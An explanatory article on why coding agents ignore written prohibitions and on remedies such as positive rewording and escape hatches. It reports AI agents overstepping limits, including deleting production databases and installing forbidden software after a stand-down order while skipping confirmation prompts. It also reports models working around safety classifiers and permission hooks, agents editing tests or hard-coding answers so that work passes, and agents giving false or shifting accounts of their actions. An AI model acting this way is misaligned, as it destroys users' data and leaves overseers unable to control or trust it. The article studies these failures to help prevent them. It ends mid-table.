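# Positive instructions and escape hatches as remedies for ignored prohibitions in coding agents

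## Coding agents, their instruction files and the advice to phrase rules positively

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and works through a programming task in many steps. Developers steer these agents with written rules, many of them prohibitions such as "leave the production database alone", "never edit generated code" and "don't touch the tests". When an agent breaks a prohibition, as sometimes happens, developers commonly try one of two remedies. They restate the prohibition as an action to take, or they give the agent a permitted alternative for when it cannot finish the task within the rules. Either remedy adds a sentence or two to a text file. Judging whether it works requires being clear about what a rule is, how it reaches the model and what counts as success.

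In a well-known failure in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing in the live system may change. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was trying out the agent on a project. Fortune (2025) reported that the deleted database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion on X and called it unacceptable. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

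Why the agent did it is much less clear. When Lemkin asked, the agent produced text saying it had panicked at empty query results and violated explicit instructions. That text is weak evidence, because a language model composes such an account after the fact, and the same agent had also generated a false claim that a rollback would not work. Replit's response is a better guide to what the company thought was missing. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan, but his list of fixes did not include a better-worded instruction. Separating the databases is enforcement, meaning a check or restriction outside the model that applies whatever the model decides.

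Models have improved since then. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model from September, Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 as "less likely to ignore explicit constraints" than its predecessors. But when Anthropic monitored its own internal use, it still found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, and launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

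### How a written rule reaches the model

The model takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's prompt, runs its tools and applies permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model responds with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can repeat this loop hundreds of times, and the prompt grows each time.

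Developers keep standing rules in a context file, a text file of instructions that the harness loads at the start of each session. The file is usually named AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The Codex prompt is a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. From highest priority to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The developer role does not necessarily refer to the person using the agent. Before the user's request, Codex places a developer-role message about the sandbox, which covers file permissions and network access, and then any developer instructions from a configuration file. It then adds a user-role message that gathers the user's standing instructions from several sources, with the more specific ones later, followed by a short note of the working directory and shell. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*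 also places the contents of any AGENTS.md among these items, before the request.

Similarly, Anthropic explains that Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md as a user message immediately after the system prompt. The harness does not reread the file on each turn, so a mid-session edit has no effect until the user compacts the conversation, opens the file through the memory command or starts a new session. A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory loads only when the agent reads files there, so its rules are not in the prompt until then.

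A rule against editing generated code may be one line near the top of a very long text. The request, the source files the agent has opened, error messages and command output all follow it. A single debugging session can add tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Anthropic warns in its guide to Claude Code that performance degrades as this material accumulates and that the model may start "forgetting" earlier instructions. In Codex, once the conversation passes a length threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

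The loop that Bolin describes does not check tool calls against the context file. The harness may refuse a command, but it does so based on its permission settings. When a written rule works, it does so by changing what the model is likely to produce next. Anthropic therefore calls CLAUDE.md instructions "advisory" and contrasts them with hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points and can, for example, block every write to a given folder.

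### What a rule demands and how it is worded

The advice to say what to do instead of what to avoid conflates two properties of a rule, its content and its wording. A rule's content can be a prohibition, which forbids an action, or a requirement, which makes one mandatory. Either can be worded negatively, with "do not" or "never", or positively, without such terms.

This example adapts a line from Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026), a guide to writing context files. A script generates part of the code from a contract, which describes the program's interface, and nobody should edit the generated files by hand.

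| | Negative wording | Positive wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibition** | Do not edit files under src/Generated by hand. | Leave every file under src/Generated exactly as the script wrote it. |
| **Requirement** | Never finish a contract change without running the script. | After every contract change, run the script. |

The two sentences in each row have the same content, since a run that satisfies one also satisfies the other. The rows differ in content, so a run can satisfy one row and not the other. An agent that runs the script and then patches the output by hand has met the requirement but broken the prohibition. An agent that changes the contract, never runs the script and leaves the generated files alone has obeyed the prohibition but failed the requirement.

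"Never finish without running the script" is in a sense also a prohibition, on finishing early. But an agent that is going to deliver the change can obey it only by running the script, so it belongs with the requirements. Lemkin's "not without permission" was similarly mixed, since it was worded negatively but required the agent to get approval before any change. The freeze itself was a plain prohibition.

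A positive directive names an action to take, such as "run the script." An instruction can avoid negation without being a positive directive. "Leave every file exactly as the script wrote it" contains no "not," but it gives the agent nothing to do. Suppose a developer replaces "do not edit these files" with "run the script" and the agent stops editing them. The improvement could come from removing the negation or from giving the agent another way to make the change it was trying to make by hand. A developer who credits the grammar may rewrite other prohibitions in ways that supply no alternative action and help very little. Microsoft's original line includes both the prohibition and the alternative action: "Do not edit files under src/Generated; run ./eng/generate.ps1."

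### Who gives the advice, and for what

The advice appears almost word for word in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's reference for its current models: "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". The guide lists this among ways to control the format of responses. Its example is to ask for smoothly flowing paragraphs of prose instead of telling the model not to use markdown, the markup behind headings and bullet points.

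The advice to phrase rules positively suits formatting unusually well, because every response has some format and naming the one you want largely rules out the others. This is often not true of prohibitions in a codebase. An agent can do countless acceptable things besides deleting the production database, and telling it to do one of them does not rule out that it will also delete the database.

Anthropic does not treat the advice as a general law of prompting. The sample prompts for coding on the same page are full of "do not" and "don't". Under general principles, Anthropic improves the command "NEVER use ellipses" by explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud, but keeps the word "never". In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic attributes repeated violations of a written rule mainly to overlong files, in which single lines are easily overlooked, and advises developers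 to prune them.

Microsoft's guide, which covers AGENTS.md and GitHub Copilot's instruction files, focuses more on how strongly rules are worded than on whether they are phrased positively or negatively. It advises developers to reserve "always", "never" and "must" for absolute rules, treating positive and negative words alike. Its example context file has an instruction to preserve the public data format and, on the next line, one never to log secrets. The GitHub guidance that Microsoft summarises recommends including a project overview, the technology stack, coding guidelines, the project's structure and pointers to important resources.

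A developer who applies the formatting tip to a ban on destructive commands is therefore extending it well beyond the case Anthropic offers for it. That may turn out to be justified, but it needs separate evidence.

An escape hatch is an instruction or tool that gives the agent an action it may take when it cannot finish the task within the rules. For example, in one of Anthropic's sample prompts, if the task is infeasible or a test is incorrect, the agent should "inform me rather than working around them".

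### Compliance rate and pass rate

Experiments on these remedies report two different numbers. The compliance rate is the share of runs, among those where a rule applied, in which the agent followed it:

compliance rate = runs in which the agent followed the rule ÷ runs in which the rule applied

The pass rate is the share of tasks whose final code passes the evaluation tests, whether or not the agent followed any rules.

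Calculating a compliance rate requires judgment about which runs a rule applied to. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the chief executive of Railway, the hosting provider, confirmed the incident and the recovery of the data. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's side and reproduces the explanation that the agent generated afterwards. The explanation quotes a rule that begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a version-control program, and the agent had deleted a storage volume through Railway's programming interface without using git. Read strictly, the rule did not apply, and the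 run would be left out of the count. The explanation also quotes an order never to guess, which applied to everything the agent did, but for most steps in a run it would be hard to tell whether the agent had obeyed it. Crane takes the explanation as an admission that the agent broke every rule it had, though someone scoring the run for an experiment could not be so sure.

A high compliance rate can also reveal little about whether a rule works. If the agent would have run the code formatter anyway, a rule requiring it will score near 100% and change nothing. Compliance is more informative for against-default rules, which require something the agent would not otherwise do. Anthropic suggests a similar test for CLAUDE.md, which is to ask whether removing each line would cause Claude to make mistakes and to cut the line if it wouldn't. Bans on catastrophic acts are hard to test this way because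 an agent rarely deletes a database even without a rule, so it takes a great many ordinary runs to tell whether a ban has any effect.

A rule can raise the compliance rate while lowering the pass rate. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks, 20 of which include a wrong test that the evaluation also uses. Without a rule, the agent writes code to fit the wrong test in 15 of those 20 tasks and reports the fault in the other 5. The developer then adds a rule to report wrong tests and not write code to fit them. The agent now reports the fault in 18 of the 20 tasks and fits its code to the wrong test in 2. It passes 70 of the other 80 tasks with or without the rule. Compliance on the 20 faulty tasks rises from 25% to 90%, while the overall pass rate falls from 85% to 72%. All 13 lost passes were programs written to satisfy a wrong test, but someone who looked only at the pass rate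 would conclude that the rule had made the agent worse at programming.

Conversely, an instruction to keep working until every test passes may well raise the pass rate, but some of the new passes may come from an agent that edited a test it was told not to change.

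## Finding out why a prohibition is being ignored

Before rewording a prohibition that an agent keeps breaking, a developer should check that the rule was in the prompt when the agent broke it. Rules in a subdirectory's file load late, and long files may load only in part. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in a session with a 200,000-token context window, if a rule file that loads on demand exceeds 40,000 characters, the model receives only the start of the file and a note to read the rest. A prohibition near the end of that file may never reach the model, however it is worded.

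If the model did receive the rule, there are four causes to check. The developer can test for each by changing one thing and running the task again.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden action is the model's strong default. | The agent does it often without the rule, and less often but still too often with it. | Name a specific action to take instead. If a single violation would be costly, add enforcement. |
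| Naming the action makes it likelier. | The agent does it more often with the rule than without it. | Take the name out and describe what you want. |
| Another instruction pulls the other way. | The agent obeys once the developer removes the other instruction. | Delete or narrow that instruction, or state which of the two takes precedence. |
| The prohibition leaves no allowed way to finish. | The agent obeys on tasks it can finish within the rules and breaks the ban on tasks it can't. | Add an escape hatch. |

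A single failed run doesn't show whether the agent has a strong default that the prohibition failed to overcome, or whether mentioning the banned behavior prompted it. Suppose a rule bans a certain date library and the agent uses the library anyway in 6 of 20 runs. The developer deletes the rule and runs the task 20 more times on a disposable copy of the project. If the agent now uses the library in 15 runs, the ban was reducing its use but was too weak to overcome a strong default. If the agent uses it in only 1 run, the ban itself may be prompting the agent to use the library, though with so few runs the difference could still be chance.

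Asking the agent why it broke the rule is no substitute for these comparisons. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that installed software after being ordered not to. In its first report, the agent blamed a technical failure caused by a missing dependency. Under structured questioning later, it described a policy violation. The two accounts suggest different causes, and they differed because of how people asked.

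It also makes sense to diagnose each rule separately. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) matched 621 versions of context files from 268 code repositories with 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made in those repositories, and wrote scripts to check whether the changes followed the instructions. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions divided sharply into those that agents followed consistently and those that they never followed. If violations were random slips, most rules would fall somewhere in the middle. A rule that an agent never follows therefore probably has a specific, identifiable problem.

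### The forbidden thing is the model's default

The most detailed measurements of a default competing with a ban concern single words. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, openly released model with 7 billion parameters. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each have one natural one-word answer. Some ask for facts, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and others are idioms missing their last word, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the".

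Each prompt came in two forms. The plain form asked for a one-word answer, and the other also told the model not to use the natural answer, which is "Au" in the gold example. Rana used the plain form to calculate the probability that the model gives the forbidden word when there is no ban, summed over different capitalisations. The paper calls this probability semantic pressure, or P₀.

Rana then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place, 40,000 answers in all, and counted those that contained the forbidden word. The violation rate rose with P₀, and Rana fitted this curve to it:

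p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

Here p is the predicted share of answers that break the ban, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. For a word with weak pressure, P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, so p is about 6%. For a word with strong pressure, P₀ = 0.9, the sum is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, so p is about 39%.

The observed rates were 5% for prompts with P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for prompts with P₀ of 0.8 or more. The fit is rougher in between, where the rate stayed at 21% to 22% across the 0.4–0.6 and 0.6–0.8 groups. Individual prompts also varied widely around the curve. Still, the overall pattern is that a ban greatly weakens a strong default, but not enough, since a word that the model would otherwise give 90% of the time still appears in roughly 40% of answers.

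Rana also looked at where in the model the ban fails. Qwen2.5-7B computes its next word in 28 successive layers, and a researcher can estimate the forbidden word's probability at each one. The probability stays close to zero through most of the layers and rises in the last several, where two kinds of component affect it. Attention components, which bring in information from earlier in the prompt, including the ban, lower the word's raw score at the very end. Feed-forward components, which transform the information gathered so far, raise it. On the highest-pressure prompts, feed-forward components in the last layer raised the score by 12.4 points in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention components lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The ban therefore does affect the model's computation, but close to the end the push toward the familiar answer is stronger.

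To check that these late layers matter, Rana took the model's internal state from the run without the ban and inserted it into the run with the ban, one layer at a time. This changed almost nothing in the early layers, but in the last two it raised the forbidden word's probability by 24 to 38 percentage points in the cases where the model had obeyed. The ban therefore took effect through the late layers.

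Other work on negation also found a signal that is present but too weak. Researchers have known for years that language models handle "not" badly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites 2023 tests in which larger models were, if anything, less sensitive to negation, until instruction training improved matters. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retested six newer open models on sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", for which a model might supply "bird". The models preferred the right answer on only 45% to 58% of the negated sentences, but adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. When the researchers disabled attention in the later layers, accuracy on negated sentences rose for all six models, in one case from 45% to 66%. Like Rana,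 they place the problem late in the computation. They blame attention, though, while Rana found that feed-forward components made the larger difference, so the details may depend on the model or the task.

Newer commercial models still have some of this weakness. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after asking for the capital in a separate query. When models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it in 52% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it, which fits Rana's finding about pressure. These are strange questions, though, and nobody had told the models to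 avoid anything.

An agent's default in a coding task comes partly from the repository. If forty files already import a library, the agent is likely to import it again. *ContextCov* (2026) reports that agents violate written constraints partly because they favour common nearby code patterns, or finishing the task quickly, over the project's documented guidance. Its evidence is exploratory conversations with an agent about one instruction file, so it illustrates the cause without showing how common it is. In any case, agents follow rules less often when those rules go against their defaults, so a developer should expect to need more than a bare ban.

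### Naming the forbidden thing makes it likelier

The popular explanation for ignored prohibitions is the "pink elephant" effect. People told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, and a model that reads "do not use X" may similarly become more likely to use X. Psychologists call this effect in people ironic rebound, while language model researchers usually use the term priming.

The first version of Rana's paper seemed to confirm the explanation, attributing 87.5% of violations to priming. It based this on the model's attention, which is how heavily the model draws on each earlier word when it produces the next one. In those failures, the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not". But that version did not report how often the same pattern appeared when the model obeyed.

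Rana later found several errors in the code and analysis, reran every experiment and added the missing comparison between failures and successes. The attention pattern appeared in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Because it is slightly more common when the ban works, it cannot be the reason the ban fails, so the 87.5% figure no longer has any support.

A more direct test of priming is whether the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability above what it was with no ban at all. This happened in 27% of failures (170 of the 624 prompts where the model's most probable answer broke the ban) and 13% of successes (about 240 of the other 1,876). Even among the 410 or so prompts where the instruction raised the word's probability, the model avoided the word more often than not. In another 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points,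 but the word was still the most probable answer. In the remaining third, the instruction lowered it slightly or left it unchanged.

Some of the difference between 27% and 13% also follows from the definitions. The model can fail only if the word is still probable after the ban, so cases where the ban raised its probability will tend to be failures whatever the mechanism.

Priming matters most when the model has only a weak tendency to do what the ban forbids. Rana found that at low pressure, where failures are rare, the typical failure is a rise in the banned word's probability. The fitted curve also predicts more violations with the ban than without it when P₀ is below about 0.06. This is weak evidence on its own, because a logistic curve never reaches zero and would predict this at very low P₀ regardless. Leaving out the ban is still a sensible precaution if an agent has never done the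 thing, since naming it would help little and carries a small risk.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the overall effect of naming what is prohibited. It uses the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using a list of closely related words, and others try to guess it. Two open models wrote descriptions for 194 Italian cards. In one condition, the models received only the word to describe. In another, they also received the forbidden words and an instruction to avoid them and any words with the same root.

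The models committed far fewer violations when they were given the list, the opposite of what we would expect if naming mainly primed them. For gemma-3-4b, a model with 4 billion parameters, the share of descriptions that followed the rules rose from 34.0% to 91.2%. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the share rose from 24.7% to 72.2% when it had to answer at once, and reached 97.4% when it had the list and could reason first. Under the same strict scoring, human players followed the rules in 82.1% of spoken descriptions and 97.5% of carefully written ones.

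The researchers also tried steering gemma-3-4b's internal state away from the forbidden concepts while it wrote, without giving it a list of words to avoid. Only 55.7% of those descriptions followed the rules. This shows that a model may need to be told which words to avoid, although steering is not the same as writing a positive instruction.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports the results that look most like the pink elephant effect. The study used 5,000 templated prompts. Each gives a topic, tells the model not to mention a certain word, and then adds up to 1,024 tokens of related text, grammatical filler or repetition as a distraction. The researchers then measured how probable the forbidden word was in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to two models of about 20 billion parameters.

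They report that the word's probability jumped right after the ban, most strongly with related text and least with repetition. The size of the jump varied widely between models. With related text, the average rebound across distractor lengths was 4.06 bits for GPT-NeoX-20B, which made the word roughly sixteen times likelier, since each bit doubles the probability. For GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model of similar size, it was 0.09 bits. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, the rebound had halved within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths.

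The baseline for these rebound figures was the same ban followed by the longest distractors, not a prompt without a ban. A word that appeared a moment ago is more likely to come up again than one that appeared a thousand tokens ago, and this could produce much of the jump even if the prompt had said "please mention X". The researchers also measured probabilities rather than what the models wrote, and a word can become sixteen times more likely and still be very unlikely. The Taboo study is more useful for a developer because it compares a ban with no ban and counts what the models wrote.

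Larger models seem to keep some trace of a word they have been told to avoid. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models including Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a set sentence while instructed to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". When models were told not to think about the word, it was less active inside them than when they were told to think about it, but still more active than normal. The experiment measured internal activity while the model wrote a sentence about something else, so it is weak evidence of whether the word would end up in the text.

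Naming a forbidden thing can make a model more likely to produce it (the "pink elephant" effect), but this does not explain most failures. In one small model, naming had this effect in about a quarter of failures. Where researchers compared a ban with no ban, the ban helped. Rana advises against naming the forbidden word but did not test other phrasings. Removing the name from a rule is therefore risky, because if the ban was reducing violations, as bans usually do, a vaguer rule may reduce them less.

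### Another instruction pulls the other way

People add to context files over time, so a general instruction may conflict with a ban written at a different time. The case that Cuadros and Maiga describe happened in a research system at a university laboratory, where six agents shared the daily work. The main agent, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had unrestricted use of the command line. Its standing guidelines included "Be resourceful before asking. Try to figure it out." They also included an instruction to ask first about anything uncertain, with no rule for which instruction took priority. None of the guidelines covered installing software.

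The main agent had recommended that the laboratory install a developer tool immediately. A second agent, which reviewed the main agent's work, objected, and the head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The reviewing agent told the main agent to hold off on installing the tool, and the main agent acknowledged the message. Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. The main agent presented the tool as the answer to a configuration problem, and the head of the laboratory replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The main agent took this as approval and started the installation in the same turn.

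The agent did the following in about twelve minutes. Its first install command stopped at a confirmation prompt, so it ran the command again with an option that skips the prompt. This installed 107 components and overwrote the registry that listed the agent's 17 original skills. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and tried to set up authentication. When that failed, it tried a command that needs administrator rights, which the operating system blocked. The head of the laboratory noticed and told the agent to stop.

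Cuadros and Maiga call this a directive weighting error, in which a general instruction to be resourceful outweighed a specific ban after the forwarded thread made the general one more salient. This reading is plausible, but they call it an interpretation, and they can't separate it from other explanations with only one incident. The agent had recommended the tool itself earlier that day, so the ban also had to overcome something like a strong default. The ban existed only as a message in a conversation, and the agent could use the ambiguous reply as an excuse to set it aside. To find out whether "be resourceful" was responsible, someone would have to replay the episode without that line and see whether the agent still installed the tool.

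More ordinary conflicts arise between files. In Claude Code, a developer can keep personal rules alongside the project's rules. The project's rules come later in the prompt, but *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that neither set overrides the other and that the model may follow either one. If a ban in the project's file fails for one developer but works for everyone else on the team, the cause is probably in that developer's personal file.

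A rule can also conflict with the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) discusses lines such as "Use print() for progress messages", which described the code when written but stayed in the file after the code changed. Agents follow the outdated line. This may be partly because Claude Code introduces the context file with a statement that its instructions override any default behavior, while the code arrives only as tool output. *ContextCov* describes the opposite failure, in which agents follow nearby code instead of the file. The developer therefore has to check which source the agent followed. The stale-file study's remedy is to add a sentence stating which source takes precedence, and the same approach should also suit two conflicting rules. If one of the rules is out of date, deleting it is better.

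### The prohibition leaves no allowed way to finish

An agent that must make every test pass without changing any of them has no good option when a test is wrong. If it edits the test, it looks like an agent that ignores prohibitions. But the same agent may obey the ban on every task where the tests are right, which distinguishes this conflict between instructions from a strong default.

The word studies contain a version of this problem. Rana selected prompts with a single best answer, allowed only one word and then banned that answer, so the model could obey only by giving a worse one. If "Au" is banned, for example, no other single word answers a question about the symbol for gold as well. The 44% violation rate at high pressure therefore reflects both a strong default and the lack of a good permitted answer, and it doesn't measure how often a model breaks bans on its defaults in general.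 Taboo allows many acceptable ways to describe a word, and even the 4-billion-parameter model kept the rules in 91% of descriptions. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but one would expect fewer violations when good alternatives exist.

For a coding agent, the equivalent of a good permitted answer is another way to complete the task or, if the task is impossible, an escape hatch. Stronger wording, such as writing the ban in capital letters, provides neither.

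### From single words to the actions of a coding agent

Most of the evidence about defaults and naming comes from small models that produce a word or a short description, so it may not apply to large agents that carry out long tasks.

A ban on a word contains that word, so the model would only have to copy it to break the ban. A rule such as "Leave the production database alone" contains no command that deletes a database, so the agent would have to compose one. Some coding rules, however, are closer to the word experiments. *ContextCov* reproduces part of the instruction file for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, including a line that begins "NEVER use" and then gives the exact command, `npm run compile`. The research on priming is most likely to apply to bans that name a command, function or library.

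Rana's model also had to answer immediately, whereas a coding agent can usually reason before it acts. Reasoning made a large difference to gpt-oss-20b in the Taboo study. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) found something similar when it presented ethical proposals to 16 models as both "they should" and "they should not". Among four small open models, apparent support for the action rose from 24% to 77% when the proposal was negated, although the yes-or-no measure overstates real support. Most commercial models were steadier, and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to the framing than the non-reasoning version. Elkins and Chun note that they tested opinions about dilemmas, not whether models obey instructions.

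A large agent's size and reasoning make it more likely to obey a ban, but the length of its work makes a violation more likely. If an agent had a 1% chance of breaking a ban at each of 100 independent opportunities, it would have about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In a single-answer experiment, the same agent would appear 99% compliant. Late in a long task, the ban may also be tens of thousands of tokens back, much further than the longest distractor Mann and colleagues used.

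*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), which Voria and colleagues cite, found that coding agents used the tools named in a context file far more often than tools it did not name, and that they generally followed the file's instructions. Developers mostly name a tool because they want the agent to use it, so this result shows that agents respond to a recommendation. It would support the pink elephant effect only if agents also used a tool more after a file had forbidden it. Experiments that vary the wording of a rule and count how often coding agents follow it provide closer evidence. One of these, *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), found that the style of a written policy affects compliance.

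## Rewriting a prohibition as an action with a way out

If a prohibition fails because it is too weak to overcome a strong default, or because it leaves the agent no allowed way to finish, the developer can rewrite it in six steps:

1. State the outcome that the prohibition protects.
2. Name the action the agent should take in place of the forbidden one.
3. Check that this action excludes the forbidden one in every situation where the agent might otherwise do it.
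4. Add what the agent should do when it can't take the action.
5. Give the reason for the rule.
6. Decide whether to keep the explicit ban.

The rewritten instruction states the desired outcome first because a prohibition usually rules out only one way of causing a harm. A ban on editing tests, for example, is meant to ensure that code that passes the tests works. An agent can still get around it by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. In one of its sample prompts, Anthropic therefore asks for a solution that works for all valid inputs, and forbids hard-coded values.

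Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives an example of a rewrite that starts from the outcome. Claude Code's system prompt used to limit the model to no comments by default, and never more than one short line. That was wrong for some requests, since complex code may need a longer comment and some users want more documentation. Anthropic wanted code that suits the project, so it changed the prompt to have the model follow the surrounding code and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". This rules out long comments in a sparsely commented project and allows them elsewhere. Anthropic removed over 80% of the prompt for its newer models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of this one line.

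### When "do A" rules out B

Call the forbidden action B and its replacement A. The instruction "do A" rules out B only if two things are true:

- The agent can't do both A and B.
- The agent can do A in every situation where it might do B.

In every situation where the agent might do B, the instruction must apply, A must be possible, and it must be impossible to do both A and B from that point on. An agent that follows the instruction will then never do B. These conditions test only what the instruction requires, and an agent may still disobey it.

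Suppose a developer wants to stop an agent from deleting existing tests and is considering three replacements.

| Replacement | Can the agent follow it and still delete a test? | Can the agent always follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write new tests for the code you change. | Yes | Usually |
| Fix the code until every test that existed at the start passes. | No | No |
| Keep every test that existed at the start, and list any that still fail. | No | Yes |

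"Write new tests" doesn't work because an agent can add five tests and delete the one that was failing. "Fix the code" rules out deletion, but the agent can't follow it if a test is wrong or depends on a server that is down. The last version works because it also gives the agent something to do about a failure, although it is still partly a prohibition, since keeping a test means not deleting it.

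Anthropic's advice to ask for flowing paragraphs instead of forbidding markdown comes close to meeting the condition. A response written entirely in paragraphs can't contain a bulleted list, and the model can nearly always write paragraphs. But a paragraph can contain bold type, which is also markdown. Anthropic's longer sample prompt for the same purpose adds instructions to avoid bold and italics, and to avoid lists unless the items are truly discrete or the user asks for one.

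When a positive instruction still allows the action it was meant to replace, developers often fix it by adding "only". Osmani's *Lesson 15* gives a sample context file that allows changes to package-lock.json only through the command `npm install`. That file records the exact version of every package a JavaScript project uses. Without "only", an agent could run the command and also edit the file by hand without breaking the instruction. The word forbids every other way of changing the file, so the developer doesn't have to list them.

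A replacement instruction can also fail because the agent's tools don't support it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested written guidelines that encouraged explicit, conservative reasoning on agents with only general-purpose tools. In several categories of misbehavior, agents did worse with the guidelines than without them. The paper argues that the agents attempted fine-grained work with coarse tools, which disrupted the way they had learned to edit. Its own system combines the guidelines with specialised tools for precise, bounded operations. A developer who tells an agent to rename a function "safely across the project" should therefore check that the agent has a tool that can find every use of it.

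### The parts of an escape hatch

If the agent can't carry out the instructed action, it needs another permitted action that also excludes the prohibited one. When editing tests is prohibited, for example, the fallback could be "Leave the test unchanged and report it", which an agent can nearly always do. "Report the faulty test" isn't enough, because an agent can report a test and then edit it anyway.

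A complete escape hatch has four parts: a trigger, a permitted action, someone to receive the report, and an instruction about the unfinished work. Anthropic's sample about reporting incorrect tests has the first three but lacks an instruction about the unfinished work.

The trigger for the way out should be something the agent can observe before it acts. "If the test contradicts the written specification" is a better trigger than "If you get stuck", because an agent can always try one more thing, including the forbidden thing, before it counts as stuck. If the trigger is too broad, the agent stops to ask about routine work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends pausing only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide, and advises that listing every case is unnecessary for that model. Older or smaller models may need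 examples.

If nobody is there to receive the agent's report, as in an overnight run, a question to the user just stops the work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* offers a prompt for such runs that opens by telling the model that nobody is watching and that questions will block the work. The model should then go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request and stop for destructive ones. If the agent must stop for particular confirmations, Anthropic suggests listing them directly after that opening. It also warns that the prompt can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

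The agent also needs a way to report problems. Its final summary is usually enough, but during a long run a developer may want to hear about a problem before the end. Anthropic describes a tool for this that displays a message to the user without ending the agent's turn. Claude Fable 5 rarely calls the tool unless the system prompt also includes instructions for when to use it, so a developer has to supply both.

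When part of a task is blocked, the agent could abandon the whole task, undo its changes, or leave out the blocked part and finish everything else. The choice depends on whether a partial change is safe to keep. In its prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic chooses the last option and has the model "say exactly what you left out and why". That suits a set of independent bug fixes. It would be a bad choice for a change that must happen everywhere or nowhere, such as a new format for stored data, because a partial change would leave some parts of the program unable to read what others write.

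### Giving the reason and keeping the ban

A reason helps an agent apply a rule to cases the developer didn't foresee. The rule in the PocketOS incident named only git commands. If the rule had included the reason, that the company must not lose customers' data, it would at least have been clear that it covered more than git. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 tends to perform better when it understands the intent behind a request, but gives no figures.

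But a reason can also give the agent grounds for an exception. Cuadros and Maiga's agent later explained that it had installed the forbidden tool because the benefits were so high that "it surely invalidates the previous 'stand down' order". That may not be the real cause. Still, a developer who writes "don't install this yet, because we haven't tested it" leaves open whether a successful test would lift the ban. It is safer to name who can lift the ban and to require that their approval mention the specific action.

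The last step is to decide whether to keep the explicit ban next to its replacement. If the replacement fully excludes the forbidden action and the agent has no strong tendency toward it, the ban adds little. Otherwise the ban should usually stay, because bans reduced violations in the experiments that compared them with no ban. Keeping it also helps anyone who later edits the file, since an instruction like "commit with the hook running" doesn't make it obvious that agents once skipped the hook.

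### AgentGuard's rule form

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) presents a system that writes rules of this kind from records of failed runs. Each rule has five fields, which also make a good template for writing rules by hand. In the paper's simplified example, an agent changes a test's assertion, the line that states the expected result, to make the test pass.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
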